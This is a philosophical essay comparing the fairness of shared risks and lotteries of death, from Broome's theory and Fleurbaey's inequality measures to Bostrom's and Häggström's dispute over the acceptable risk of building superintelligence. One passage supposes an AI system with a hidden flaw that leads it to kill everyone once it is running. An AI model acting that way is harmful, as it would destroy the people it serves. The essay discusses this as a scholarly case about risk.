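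The philosopher Brad Hooker finds this implausible. Suppose a dose of medicine could save either your life or my little finger, and a life matters a thousand times more than a finger. Hooker sees no reason to run even a 1 in 1,000 risk that the medicine goes to me, and thinks it completely fair to give it to you because your claim is stronger.

Piller answers that Broome's theory permits this verdict. We have to compare two losses of fairness. If the claims are in the ratio 51 to 49, giving the good to the person with the stronger claim takes a 49% chance away from someone whose claim is nearly as good. A lottery risks only a slightly less fair outcome, so it seems better. If the ratio is 90 to 10, giving the good outright takes away only a small chance, while a lottery might give it to someone whose claim is one ninth as strong, so Piller would not hold one. Lazenby's ordering seems to favour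 giving the good to the person with the stronger claim in both cases, since a lottery always carries some risk of a less fair outcome.

James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood raise a practical objection. They doubt that anyone can calculate how much stronger a claim to keep an arm is than a claim to keep a finger. Sharadin points out that a lottery needs only the ratio between claims, which is sometimes obvious. Two people who will each die without a medicine have equal claims to it, even if nobody can put a number on either. He adds that measuring claims is a separate task from saying what fairness requires once we know them. Saunders (2009) argues in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases* that such lotteries also remain a possible answer when a rescuer must choose between groups of different sizes.

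A shared risk cannot be weighted in this way, because everyone has the same chance of survival, however strong their claim. Suppose some engineers weaken their claims to protection from a project by taking well-paid jobs on it, knowing that it might kill everyone. A weighted lottery would give better odds to people who had no part in the project, but a shared risk gives everyone the same odds, which are proportional to people's claims only if those claims are equal.

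### Survival as the good

We apply Broome's two tests to Ada and Ben, who have equal claims to survive. The table adds two cases to the original three, one where both are certain to live and one where both are certain to die.

| Option | Chance of survival (Ada, Ben) | Survivors | Equal chances? | Equal outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both certain to live | 1, 1 | both | yes | yes |
| Both certain to die | 0, 0 | neither | yes | yes |
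| Shared risk | 1/2, 1/2 | both or neither | yes | yes |
| Lottery | 1/2, 1/2 | one | yes | no |
| Fixed victim | 1, 0 | Ada | no | no |

The shared risk passes both tests, because either both claims are met or neither is, depending on how the coin lands. The lottery passes only the test for equal chances, so the shared risk is fairer. The disputes about surrogate satisfaction don't change this, because even if Wasserman is right that an equal chance gives people nothing, Ada and Ben still end up with the same thing under the shared risk.

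But certain death for both passes the same tests, as Broome accepts. He writes that if all the candidates get the same amount of the good, fairness is perfectly achieved even if they get very little, "or indeed none at all". Piller notes that when claims are equal and we can satisfy either all of them or none, the two options are equally fair, although we clearly ought to satisfy them all. Killing 8 billion people is therefore as fair, in this sense, as leaving them all alive. Broome would condemn the killing for other reasons, but if extinction can be perfectly fair, then perfect fairness is only a weak reason to choose an option.

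If we apply the formula literally, the result is even stranger when claims are unequal. Suppose Ada's claim to survive is twice as strong as Ben's. If both live, they get the same amount of the good, which is not in proportion to their claims. If both die, each gets nothing, which is exactly in proportion because twice nothing is nothing. The formula therefore implies that extinction is fairer than everyone surviving.

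Broome says he does not mean "proportion" too precisely, and Ada would hardly object to Ben's survival when she survives too. More importantly, the principle was not designed for such a case. Broome thinks fairness is meant "to mediate between the conflicting claims of different people", and Sharadin notes that his account is not aimed at claims that do not compete.

### Claims that do not compete

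Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, discusses lotteries for cases in which there is not enough of a good to go round. Spiekermann finds wide agreement on two conditions for holding one: the good must be indivisible in practice, and there must be more claims to it than units of it. Both conditions are met if Ada and Ben each need a kidney and the hospital has only one. One of them will go without whatever the hospital does, and if Ben loses the lottery and asks why, the hospital can answer that he had the same chance as Ada.

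Now suppose the hospital has two kidneys, one for each patient, but it tosses a coin and throws both away if the coin lands tails. Ada and Ben each have a half chance of a transplant, and they are certain to end up with the same outcome, so the procedure is perfectly fair by Broome's tests. It is also absurd, because Ada and Ben were not competing for anything and there was no conflict for the coin to settle. If it lands tails, the hospital cannot justify leaving them without kidneys by telling them that their odds were the same.

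A shared risk of death is like the coin toss for two kidneys if declining the risk would keep everyone alive. Henning observes that when a rescuer can save only Ada or Ben, any chance that Ada survives is a chance that she survives instead of Ben. When they share a risk, they survive or die together, so avoiding it would meet both their claims.

In the sinking boat example from Gajdos and colleagues, by contrast, the four passengers do compete for the lifeboat's two places. If the skipper lets everyone board, he can justify the risk to each passenger by saying that he would otherwise have had to leave two of them behind. Broome's theory also counts letting everyone board as fairer than drawing lots. But suppose the ship is sound and the skipper puts all four passengers in the overloaded lifeboat to win a bet. The odds and possible outcomes are the same as before, but he has no justification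 to offer them, because equal odds cannot justify the gamble without the shortage of places.

Anyone who defends a shared risk as a fair way to settle competing claims therefore has to show that declining it would leave someone's claim unmet. Sometimes this is true. Suppose that Ben has a fatal disease that only a new technology can cure, and that the technology has a 10% chance of killing both him and Ada. If nobody uses it, Ben is certain to die and Ada is certain to live. If they use it, each has a 90% chance of living, and the outcome will be equal either way. Broome's theory then favours the technology on grounds of fairness, and the expected number of survivors rises from 1 to 1.8. (Whether old and young people compete in this way over the timing of AI depends on what each group stands to lose.)

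Even here, fairness alone cannot settle whether to use the technology. If it had a 99% chance of killing them both, using it would still be fairer by Broome's tests, since Ada and Ben would have equal chances and equal outcomes. But Ada's chance of survival would fall from 100% to 1%, while Ben's would rise only from zero to 1%, and the expected number of survivors would fall from 1 to 0.02. A defender of the gamble also has to say how much risk to Ada the benefit to Ben justifies.

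### Whether an unknown danger is a lottery

In the cases so far, a coin toss decides who lives. The danger of a new technology isn't settled by a coin toss, and it is doubtful whether this kind of uncertainty is a lottery at all. Henning defines a lottery as an allocation procedure that someone designs to give outcomes particular probabilities. He also suggests, more tentatively, that whoever holds the lottery must intend the decision to depend on chance.

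He illustrates this with a racist captain who lets someone die because of the colour of their skin. A few days earlier, a colleague had tossed a coin to decide whether to join the captain on that shift. If the colleague had come, the captain would have hidden his prejudice and chosen differently. The coin toss made a different decision equally likely, but it would be ridiculous to say the captain gave the victim a fair lottery. Similarly, a company that releases a technology with a 10% chance of killing everyone does not use that uncertainty to settle a conflict between people's claims. The danger is a side effect of something the company does for other reasons.

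Spiekermann accepts that randomness plays different roles in a lottery and in what he calls social risk. The organiser of a lottery chooses it to be fair, while in social risk it is an unavoidable feature of an action that promises benefits. In both cases, he thinks the losers are owed a good reason to accept the result, and equal odds are not enough. He thinks the result should also have been one that could easily have gone the other way, and that the loser could have won.

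Whether this is true depends on the kind of probability involved. If someone tosses a fair coin and covers it with a cup before looking, the probability of heads is still 1/2 for her, because she has no evidence of how it landed. Spiekermann calls this an epistemic probability. The objective chance of heads, which he bases on the widest evidence that is or could be available, is now either 0 or 1. He reads Broome as wanting more than an epistemic probability, because Broome thinks a candidate has a complaint if her winning was "never on the cards".

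Spiekermann bases one example on a lottery that Dutch universities once used to allocate places. Suppose each applicant received a random number, and 25 years later an official looks up two former applicants' numbers to decide which of them gets a scarce good. Neither remembers their number, so the odds look even to everyone. But the loser went to Groningen because of his number, and there he made his friends and became the person he is. To win, he would have needed a different number, which would probably have given him a different life. Spiekermann thinks that "you could easily have won" is a poor reason to give him, and that a fresh coin toss would be better.

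He applies the same reasoning to a case from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine will kill about 1,000 of them, while another would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. In one version of the case, the first vaccine gives each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of a random fatal complication. In another, 1,000 children have genes that make it fatal, but there is no time to find out who they are. Frick sees no important difference between the two versions. He compares them to a ticket for a future lottery draw and a scratch card with the same odds that has already won or lost, and argues that a buyer has no self-interested reason to prefer either.

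Spiekermann replies that the buyer could have picked another scratch card, whereas the children with the fatal genes could never have been among the survivors. Michael Otsuka grants that this difference exists but thinks it "should not count for that much", and Spiekermann claims only that it might tip the balance in some cases.

The danger from a new technology may well be more like the fatal genes than the random complication. Suppose that an AI system has a hidden flaw that will lead it to kill everyone once it is running. Its developers may put the risk at 10%, but that figure describes their ignorance, and nobody has any chance of surviving if they go ahead. If there is no flaw, nobody was in danger. Spiekermann argues that a coin toss can be a matter of objective chance even if the laws of physics fix the result, because no human could predict it. A flaw that engineers could find in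 principle is different. Further testing might find it before it killed anyone, whereas no amount of study would improve the odds of a fair coin.

Spiekermann's reason also fits a shared risk badly when the chance is genuine. Saying that the loser could easily have won compares the actual world with a nearby one in which the winner and the loser have changed places. A shared risk offers no such world, since Ada never lives while Ben dies. If it goes badly, one could say that everyone could easily have survived, but that sounds more like a criticism of the gamble than a reason to accept it. Spiekermann remarks that dead losers do not ask for reasons, so he changes the vaccine case to have the victims live on in severe pain. Extinction would leave nobody to hear a reason afterwards, so whoever owes people one has to give it to them in advance.

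Lotteries can also keep bias out of a decision, and this function does not depend on objective chance. A shared risk does this up to a point, since nobody can use it to favour Ada over Ben. But Spiekermann, who credits the observation to Alex Voorhoeve, notes that an official can also be biased in choosing to hold a lottery. If the only alternative is to give a good to Ada outright, an official who prefers Ben may choose the lottery to give him a chance. Similarly, a company that expects large profits if everyone survives may accept a risk that other people would refuse, and its judgement is not corrected by everyone facing the same risk.

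### Who has a claim in the first place

Broome's theory starts from claims that people already have. Tomlin argues that this makes fairness too narrow. If fairness is only the proportional satisfaction of claims, it cannot help us decide who should have claims or criticise how claims are distributed. It also cannot guide us in distributing "unowed goods", which we do not owe to anyone. It seems even odder that people would have no claim to fair treatment, and that treating them unfairly would not wrong them.

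Tomlin describes a divorced father who leaves his younger daughter out of a trip to the zoo. The girl next door does not go either, but the younger daughter seems to have a complaint that the neighbour does not. To explain the difference, we have to find a claim that only the daughter has, either to the same treats as her sister or to fair treatment itself. Broome holds that unfairness harms the person who suffers it, because a claim is a duty owed to that person. But this assumes that the daughter already had a claim, and it is not obvious that her father owed her a trip to the zoo.

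Tomlin's doubt matters more for the benefits of a dangerous project than for survival, since few people would deny that they have a claim not to be killed. Suppose that a company develops a technology that might kill everyone, and shares the profits only with people in its own country. People elsewhere face the same risk and get nothing. On Broome's theory, this is unfair to them only if they have a claim to some of the profits. Many of them would say that bearing the risk gives them one. That may be right, but it is a judgement about who should have a claim, and if Tomlin is correct, Broome's principle of fairness cannot support it.

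## Comparing outcomes: everyone dying together or some dying by lot

Ada and Ben each have a 1/2 chance of dying under both the lottery and the shared risk, but the lottery always leaves one of them alive and the other dead. Under the shared risk, they either both live or both die. Anyone who thinks it is bad for some people to end up much worse off than others therefore has a reason to prefer the shared risk. Broome's theory also ranks the shared risk higher when people have equal claims to survive, but a concern for equal outcomes applies whether or not anyone owes them anything.

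Many people have the opposite intuition. To them, a coin toss that might kill everyone seems worse than a draw that will kill half, because the toss's worst outcome is so much worse. Both sides consider the possible outcomes as well as each person's risk, but they disagree about what makes an outcome bad.

### Fleurbaey on risks that everyone shares

In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2010), the economist Fleurbaey looks for a way to rank social prospects that takes account of inequality. One of his conditions covers only prospects in which, whatever happens, everyone ends up equally well off. Under this condition, one such prospect is better than another if it gives each person a higher expected utility. His reason is that a population whose members always fare alike is in the same position as one person taking a risk. If each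 of them would take the risk for her own sake, their interests don't conflict, and a planner has no reason to overrule them.

Some common ways of penalising inequality violate this condition. Suppose a planner averages the square roots of people's utilities in each state and then averages the results over the states. Ann and Bob can have a utility of 1.5 each for certain, or share a gamble that gives them 4 each if a coin lands heads and 0 each if it lands tails. The gamble is better for both, since it gives each an expected utility of 2. But the planner rejects it, because the average square root is 1 for the gamble and about 1.22 for the certain option. Fleurbaey objects that a dislike of inequality cannot justify this caution, since neither option could make Ann and Bob unequal.

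His solution is for the planner to replace each possible outcome with its equality equivalent, the amount that would be just as good if everyone had it, before she averages over the states. If she uses square roots, the equality equivalent of 4 for one person and 0 for the other is 1, because the roots, 2 and 0, average 1, and 1 squared is 1. The table compares three prospects that each give Ann and Bob an expected utility of 2.

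| Prospect | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Value to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| Same fate | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 2 |
| Opposite fates | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 1 |

Ann and Bob are indifferent among all three, but Fleurbaey argues that a planner should respect their indifference about the shared gamble and not about the gamble with opposite fates, because of what she knows in each case. With opposite fates, she can't tell who will lose, but she knows that one of them will end up with 0 and the other with 4. She also knows that the loser would prefer a certain 2 if he could see how the coin will land. By choosing the certain 2, she gives priority to what the worse-off person would want if he were fully informed. When Ann and Bob share a fate, she knows no more than they do about how things will turn out, so she has no better-informed preference to put in place of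 theirs.

This argument exempts shared risks from one objection, but only on the demanding condition that people are equally well off in every state, including the good one. Suppose a project will either kill everyone or make its owners rich while leaving everyone else as they were. It does not meet Fleurbaey's condition, because only the owners would gain if it succeeded.

### What equal outcomes are worth

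We can apply the same rule to Ada and Ben, with a utility of 1 for living and 0 for dying. The shared risk scores 1/2, the lottery and the fixed victim both score 1/4, and certain death for both people scores 0. So unlike Broome's tests of fairness, this rule distinguishes killing everyone from sparing everyone. The lottery and the fixed victim tie because the score depends only on how many people die in each state. Fleurbaey replies that a planner who values fair lotteries can count having had a fair chance as part of a person's utility, as Broome proposed.

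To make outcomes equal, the rule can recommend a risk of extinction that gives everyone a much higher chance of dying. Suppose the world must either lose 10% of its people by lot or accept a shared risk of extinction. Losing 10% by lot has an equality equivalent of 0.9 squared, or 0.81. The planner would therefore prefer any shared risk below 19%, even though a risk of 18% nearly doubles everyone's chance of dying. Fleurbaey shows that his approach allows any degree of aversion to inequality. In its most extreme version, which gives absolute priority to the worst-off person in each state, a 99% risk of extinction is better than the certain death of one person. Few people who dislike inequality would go that far. A weaker aversion avoids this conclusion but gives less support to sharing a risk.

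Fleurbaey identifies another problem. Suppose Ann takes the gamble between 4 and 0 alone, while Bob has a certain 2. With square roots, this is worth about 1.71 to the planner, compared with 2 if Ann doesn't gamble. The planner counts against Ann's gamble only because it would make her and Bob unequal, even though it makes no difference to Bob. In real life, the dead are the people who face no risk at all, so on this approach, whether we should accept a new danger can depend on how well off past generations were. We could leave them out of the calculation, but then the verdict may depend on when we make it.

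When some people share a risk and nobody else bears any, one might instead require the planner to judge that risk by the expected interests of those who share it. Fleurbaey proves that this requirement, together with his other conditions, leads back to a weighted sum of expected utilities, which ranks the lottery and the shared risk equally. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) considers a narrower requirement, that the well-being of the dead should make no difference. This leaves only the utilitarian sum and a multiplicative formula, which can express any degree of aversion to inequality provided people's utilities stay within certain limits.

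### Four passengers and a lifeboat

In the sinking boat example from Gajdos and colleagues, each of the four passengers has a 1/2 risk of dying whether the skipper draws lots for the lifeboat's two places or lets everyone board. The possible death tolls differ, however, so a concern for equal outcomes and a concern about large disasters favor different choices.

| | Nobody dies | Two die | Four die | Expected deaths | Variance |
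|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw lots | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Everyone boards | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |

A skipper who wants the passengers to share a common fate will let everyone board. A catastrophe-averse skipper will draw lots, accepting two certain deaths to avoid a gamble between none and four. A skipper who considers only the expected number of deaths will have no preference.

The first two preferences conflict in general, as we can see by counting the pairs of people in which one lives and the other dies. If d people die out of N, there are d(N − d) such pairs. Drawing lots leaves four of them, since each of the two survivors can be paired with each of the two victims. If everyone boards, there are none. Now let μ be the expected number of deaths. The expected number of unequal pairs is

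μ(N − μ) − (variance of the number of deaths).

If μ stays the same, reducing the variance by one therefore adds one unequal pair on average. By this measure, a planner who makes the death toll less variable also makes outcomes more unequal.

### How many others a person dies with

Gajdos and colleagues argue that, besides individual risks and the probability of each death toll, we should consider each person's probability of dying together with a given number of others. In their example, soldiers have to patrol a dangerous area. They claim that if death is easier to face in company, it may be better to send them in groups, with the risk that a whole group dies together, than to send them separately, even if each soldier's risk and the probability of each death toll are the same either way.

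A second example shows that who dies with whom can change while the numbers of deaths stay the same. A factory has five workers and four shifts. Each shift has a 1/8 chance of an accident that kills everyone present, and at most one accident happens in a day. Worker 1 works shifts 1 and 2, worker 2 works shift 3, and worker 3 works shift 4. Workers 4 and 5 always work two shifts together, and the manager has to choose which two.

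The manager's choice changes who might die alone, but it doesn't change anyone's risk of dying. Workers 1, 4 and 5 each have a risk of 1/4, and workers 2 and 3 each have a risk of 1/8. Whatever the manager chooses, the probability is 1/2 that nobody dies, 1/4 that one person dies and 1/4 that three people die.

| Shifts of workers 4 and 5 | Worker 1: alone / with two others | Worker 2: alone / with two others | Worker 3: alone / with two others |
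|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 1/4 / 0 | 0 / 1/8 | 0 / 1/8 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 / 1/4 | 1/8 / 0 | 1/8 / 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/8 / 1/8 | 0 / 1/8 | 1/8 / 0 |

Gajdos and colleagues favour shifts 2 and 3. This choice spreads the risk of dying alone more evenly than shifts 3 and 4 do, and the risk of dying with two others more evenly than shifts 1 and 2 do. The ranking of the other two options depends on how bad it is to die alone.

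In the lottery, Ada and Ben each have a 1/2 chance of dying alone, whereas in the shared risk they can only die together. If company makes death easier, that is another reason to favour the shared risk. But the company that comforts a soldier on patrol may not comfort someone facing extinction, since everyone else's death may make one's own worse.

Counting how many others would die with someone also ignores who those people are. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, quote an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available planes is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person has a 1/4 chance of being on it, whether they fly together or take one plane each. If they fly separately, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 3/4 chance that nobody dies and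 a 1/4 chance that they all die, leaving no one in the family to grieve. Schelling thought they should take the same plane.

By contrast, the president and vice president of the United States fly separately because the country needs one of them to survive. Gajdos and colleagues note that it is also better if two parents don't die together and leave their child an orphan. In both cases, the reason against sharing a fate is the effect on the people left behind. A catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody behind, so it avoids bereavement as completely as the family flight does.

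### Keeney's conflict

Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with equal chances. Keeney proved in 1980 that, if people's risks are independent, making the risks more equal always makes the death toll more spread out. We can see why by looking at two people. If their risks p₁ and p₂ are independent, the variance of the death toll is

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂).

Suppose Ada and Ben face independent risks of death of 1/2 and 1/4. The variance of the number of deaths is 1/4 + 3/16, or 0.4375. A planner then shifts 1/8 of the risk from Ada to Ben, so that each has a risk of 3/8. The expected number of deaths is still 0.75, but the variance rises to 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or 0.46875. The chance that both die rises from 8/64 to 9/64, and the chance that neither dies rises from 24/64 to 25/64.

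The same happens whenever a planner moves some risk from the more exposed person to the less exposed one without reversing their order. If the planner moves an amount t, the variance rises by 2t(p₁ − p₂ − t), which is positive because t is at most half the gap between the two risks. In the example, the increase is 2 × 1/8 × 1/8, or 0.03125.

A person who is certain to live or certain to die adds nothing to the variance of the death toll, so the toll is most predictable when the victims are chosen in advance. With two people, choosing one in advance to die gives a variance of 0, while exposing each to an independent risk of 1/2 gives a variance of 1/2. According to Fleurbaey, Keeney emphasised that avoiding catastrophes in this way concentrates risk on some people, which goes against the most basic idea of equity.

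But for large populations, the conflict is very small as long as risks are independent. Suppose again that 8 billion people have an average risk of 10%. If a planner chose 800 million victims in advance, the death toll would be certain. With independent 10% risks, the standard deviation would be about 27,000, which is only about 0.003% of the expected toll. Only a planner extremely averse to catastrophe would choose the victims to avoid so little variation.

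### When deaths are linked

Bernard and colleagues extend Keeney's theorem to risks that are not independent. They compare probability distributions of the death toll that have the same expected number of deaths. They call one distribution more catastrophic than another if every planner who gives each further death at least as much weight as the one before would judge it at least as bad. For two people with fixed individual risks, this depends only on the chance that both die. If that chance rises by 0.1, the chance that neither dies also rises by 0.1, and the chance of exactly one death falls by 0.2. More correlation between two people's risks therefore always makes the distribution more catastrophic.

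Equalising risks is more complicated, because it may also change how the deaths are linked. Bernard and colleagues give three tables in which both risks are 3/8. These show possible results of equalising independent risks of 1/2 and 1/4. The comparison below adds the variances and the case in which the risks stay independent.

| Risks | Link between the deaths | Chance both die | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
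| 1/2 and 1/4 | independent | 1/8 | 0.4375 |
| 3/8 each | never die together | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 3/8 each | slight negative correlation | 1/8 | 0.4375 |
| 3/8 each | independent | 9/64 | 0.46875 |
| 3/8 each | always die together | 3/8 | 0.9375 |

Equalising the two risks can thus make the death toll less catastrophic, leave it unchanged or make it more catastrophic. To tell which, we compare the chance that both people die before and after the change. With a correlation of ρ, this chance is

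p₁p₂ + ρ√[ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ].

In the example, it rises if the new correlation is above −1/15. Bernard and colleagues show that Keeney's conclusion holds whenever the correlation stays the same or increases.

A better navigation system for cars could reduce the differences between good and bad drivers, which would make their risks more equal. But a software fault might make every car crash on the same day, so the system would also make drivers' deaths more closely linked.

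With more than two people, knowing the correlation between every pair is no longer enough. Bernard and colleagues give a three-person case in which every pair is uncorrelated, both before and after two of the people have their risks equalised. The variance in the number of deaths rises from 5/8 to 6/8, but the chance that all three die falls from 1/8 to zero. Whether the change makes things worse depends on how much weight a planner gives to all three dying.

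For given individual risks, the toll is most catastrophic when deaths coincide as much as possible. If everyone has the same risk, this happens when the risk is shared, so that either everyone dies or no one does. That arrangement also has the most equal outcomes. At the other extreme, the number of deaths varies as little as possible. If 8 billion people each had a 10% risk, exactly 800 million would die, and a lottery could decide who.

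### What people choose in surveys

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies that asked people to choose between policies affecting the lives of others. Of the 19 results in their summary, 13 point to a preference for the more catastrophic option, three to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. In one study, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident with the same number of deaths in separate accidents. About two thirds thought the separate accidents would be worse, and a fifth thought the single accident would be.

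Some of these results may have little to do with catastrophes. L. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked 53 people how to distribute a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave each islander with an independent 10% risk of death. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. All but one respondent chose equal doses. This is the more catastrophic option by Keeney's theorem, but the difference is small, with a standard deviation of 3 deaths for equal doses and 2.96 for unequal ones. The respondents also nearly always preferred the option they considered fairer, so they were probably responding to the unequal chances.

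People's choices depend heavily on how the question is worded. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a 1/3 chance of saving everyone and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. When the results were described as lives saved, 72% of participants chose the certain option, but only 22% did when the same results were described as deaths. When James Druckman later mentioned both the deaths and the lives saved, 43% chose the certain option.

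Even studies of the same kind of choice can produce opposite results. One team asked whether society should sacrifice one anonymous person to save 99 others, or let all 100 face an independent 1% risk. Of their 118 respondents, 100 approved of the sacrifice. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 preferred to let everyone face the risk.

Public reactions to real disasters suggest more concern about large losses than most of these surveys do. Stefánsson notes in *Catastrophic Risk* that an Austrian governor called a train accident that killed 155 people a catastrophe, while few would say the same of the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in 2010. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic report in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* that people react more strongly to rare events that kill many at once than to frequent events that kill many over a longer period. They question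 whether this reaction is merely a bias, and compare the population's losses over time from the two kinds of event.

Experiments with money can show what people want for themselves, because participants have something to lose. In one experiment that Rheinberger and Treich review, people would pay more to insure against losses that strike independently than against losses that strike everyone together. This suggests that a loss is easier to bear when others suffer it too. Other experiments found no consistent preference for sharing the same result.

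None of this is much evidence about extinction, because most of the questions about lives involved fewer than 1,000 people and all were hypothetical. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein did ask about a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, and his respondents also leaned towards accepting the catastrophic risk. Sunstein thinks people often neglect improbable disasters, and argues that losing 200 million people would be far worse than a million separate losses of 200. The psychologist Paul Slovic suggests that people cannot respond emotionally to very large numbers of deaths. If he is right, people who accept a catastrophic risk in a survey may simply not have grasped how many would die.

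### Whose objection is catastrophe aversion?

If a passenger's risk of death is 1/2 whether the skipper draws lots or lets everyone board, she can't object that boarding worsens her own chances. If the lifeboat sinks, four people die, but each loses only her own life. The larger toll matters to a planner who adds up the deaths. Catastrophe aversion therefore seems to be a reason for the planner rather than a complaint any passenger can make on her own behalf.

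Suppose instead that the overloaded lifeboat has only a 40% chance of sinking. If everyone boards, each passenger's risk falls from 50% to 40%, and the expected number of deaths falls from 2 to 1.6. But suppose the skipper gives each outcome a badness equal to the square of the number of deaths. Drawing lots then has a badness of 2², or 4, and letting everyone board has an expected badness of 0.4 × 4², or 6.4. So he draws lots, although each of the four passengers would have had a better chance of surviving if everyone had boarded. Each of them has a non-comparative complaint against the skipper's catastrophe aversion.

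By the same measure, a planner with this attitude would rather let 800 million of the world's people die by lot than accept a 2% risk that everyone dies together. Each person's risk of death would be 10% instead of 2%, and the expected number of deaths would be five times as high.

A skipper who favours common fates can also act against every passenger's interest. Using Fleurbaey's rule with square roots, he would let everyone board even if the lifeboat had a 60% chance of sinking, although drawing lots would be safer for each passenger. He could at least say that he is protecting the two people who would have lost the draw. The catastrophe-averse skipper could say only that drawing lots protects the two winners, and that is true only if the lifeboat would have sunk with everyone aboard.

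One reply is that people do care who dies with them. In a 2008 draft, Gajdos and colleagues attributed the concern for shared fates to individuals and remarked that only a "rare individual" would prefer to die alone. The published version attributes the concern to societies. If individuals have this concern, it can support a complaint. Someone who would rather die in company has a complaint against the lottery, while someone who would find it worse to die along with everyone she loves has a complaint against the shared risk. Either way, the complaint depends on how she feels about the others' deaths, and two passengers on the same boat may disagree.

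Another reply concerns the effects of large disasters on survivors. Stefánsson points out that some losses of life destabilise society more than others, and thinks that Keeney's definition is plausible only if we count such indirect losses too. If a plague killed a tenth of the population within a month, the survivors might lose their hospitals and their food supply. They could certainly complain about this additional harm, but a planner can include it in the expected losses without any special aversion to catastrophe. A disaster that kills everyone leaves no survivors to suffer these effects.

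Regulators in several European countries nevertheless treat large accidents as disproportionately bad. They limit how often accidents with at least a given number of deaths may happen, and draw this limit as a line on a graph. If the line has a slope of −2 on logarithmic scales, accidents with at least ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer. Rheinberger and Treich doubt that such limits have a sound theoretical basis. Standard cost-benefit analysis instead multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed value per life, so it values removing the lottery and removing the shared risk equally.

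Fleurbaey suspects that avoiding catastrophes no matter what it takes seems attractive only because a disaster for one generation may endanger the next. His own framework includes all future people, so it already counts that loss. Our example includes only the 8 billion people alive now. If extinction would also prevent many good future lives, then a 10% risk of extinction and the loss of 10% of the population by lot do not involve the same expected loss. This can give a planner a strong reason to avoid extinction even if she is not averse to catastrophe at all, and even if no one now alive has a personal complaint based on that reason.

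## Checking that the stakes are equal as well as the odds

In the cases so far, Ada and Ben had the same amount to lose. Suppose instead that Ada is 20 years old and Ben is 85. A new technology has a 30% chance of killing them both, and otherwise it gives each of them 20 extra years of life. They face the same odds and will live or die together, but Ada risks about 60 years of life and Ben risks about 5. A table of survival chances doesn't show this difference, because it lists both losses as "dies".

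To compare people's stakes, we have to know how long each would live without the gamble and how long if it succeeded. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes this comparison for AI, though mostly for the world's population as a whole.

### Russian roulette or surgery?

Some writers have compared building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks risky heart surgery is a better comparison. A patient with advanced heart disease may die on the operating table, but if she refuses the operation, the disease will probably kill her before long. He argues that humanity is in a similar position, because 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. If superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, never building it would also lead to deaths.

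He is right that doing nothing isn't safe. But a surgeon operates on one patient, who takes the risk for her own benefit. Operating on everyone at once would include healthy people, who may lose even if the average patient gains.

Bostrom takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, counting only the interests of people who already exist. His calculations therefore leave out the future generations that extinction would prevent.

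He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he supposes, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy and the median age. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as

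(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x has to be below 97%. If success would extend the 40 years only to 60, the limit is 33%.

The limit rises if life also gets better. Let L₀ and L₁ be life expectancy without a launch and after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life in each case. The launch then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀L₀) / (q₁L₁).

| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
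|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

These limits don't establish what level of risk is acceptable. Bostrom told a reader of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the model isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy under the given assumptions, and it doesn't account for who gains and who loses. He doesn't draw policy recommendations from his more elaborate models either.

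People may also reject a gamble that raises their life expectancy. Bostrom notes that few of us would accept a coin toss that either doubles our remaining lifespan or kills us at once. In some later models he therefore assumes that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. He uses a typical estimate from health economics, in which the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74. If we apply this to plain years, the 33% limit falls to about 26%, but the 97% limit falls only to about 93%, because the prospect of 1,400 years of life outweighs almost any ordinary degree of caution.

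### Objections to what the model counts

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects to Bostrom's restriction to people now alive. He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. If anyone calls the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one perspective implies. Häggström replies that Bostrom is responsible for choosing what to publish now and what to leave for later.

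His second objection is that the model counts people's well-being instead of their preferences. He expects that if we asked ordinary people what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, most would find the question crazy and wouldn't name even 1%. Häggström cites no survey for this. But the estimates that Bostrom borrows concern how people value a longer life, and they tell us little about how people feel about the end of humanity. (Häggström also complains that the paper doesn't mention consent, which is a matter of who has the right to decide.)

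Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised similar objections online. One pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Another argued that, by the paper's reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, in which case humanity would probably have died out long ago.

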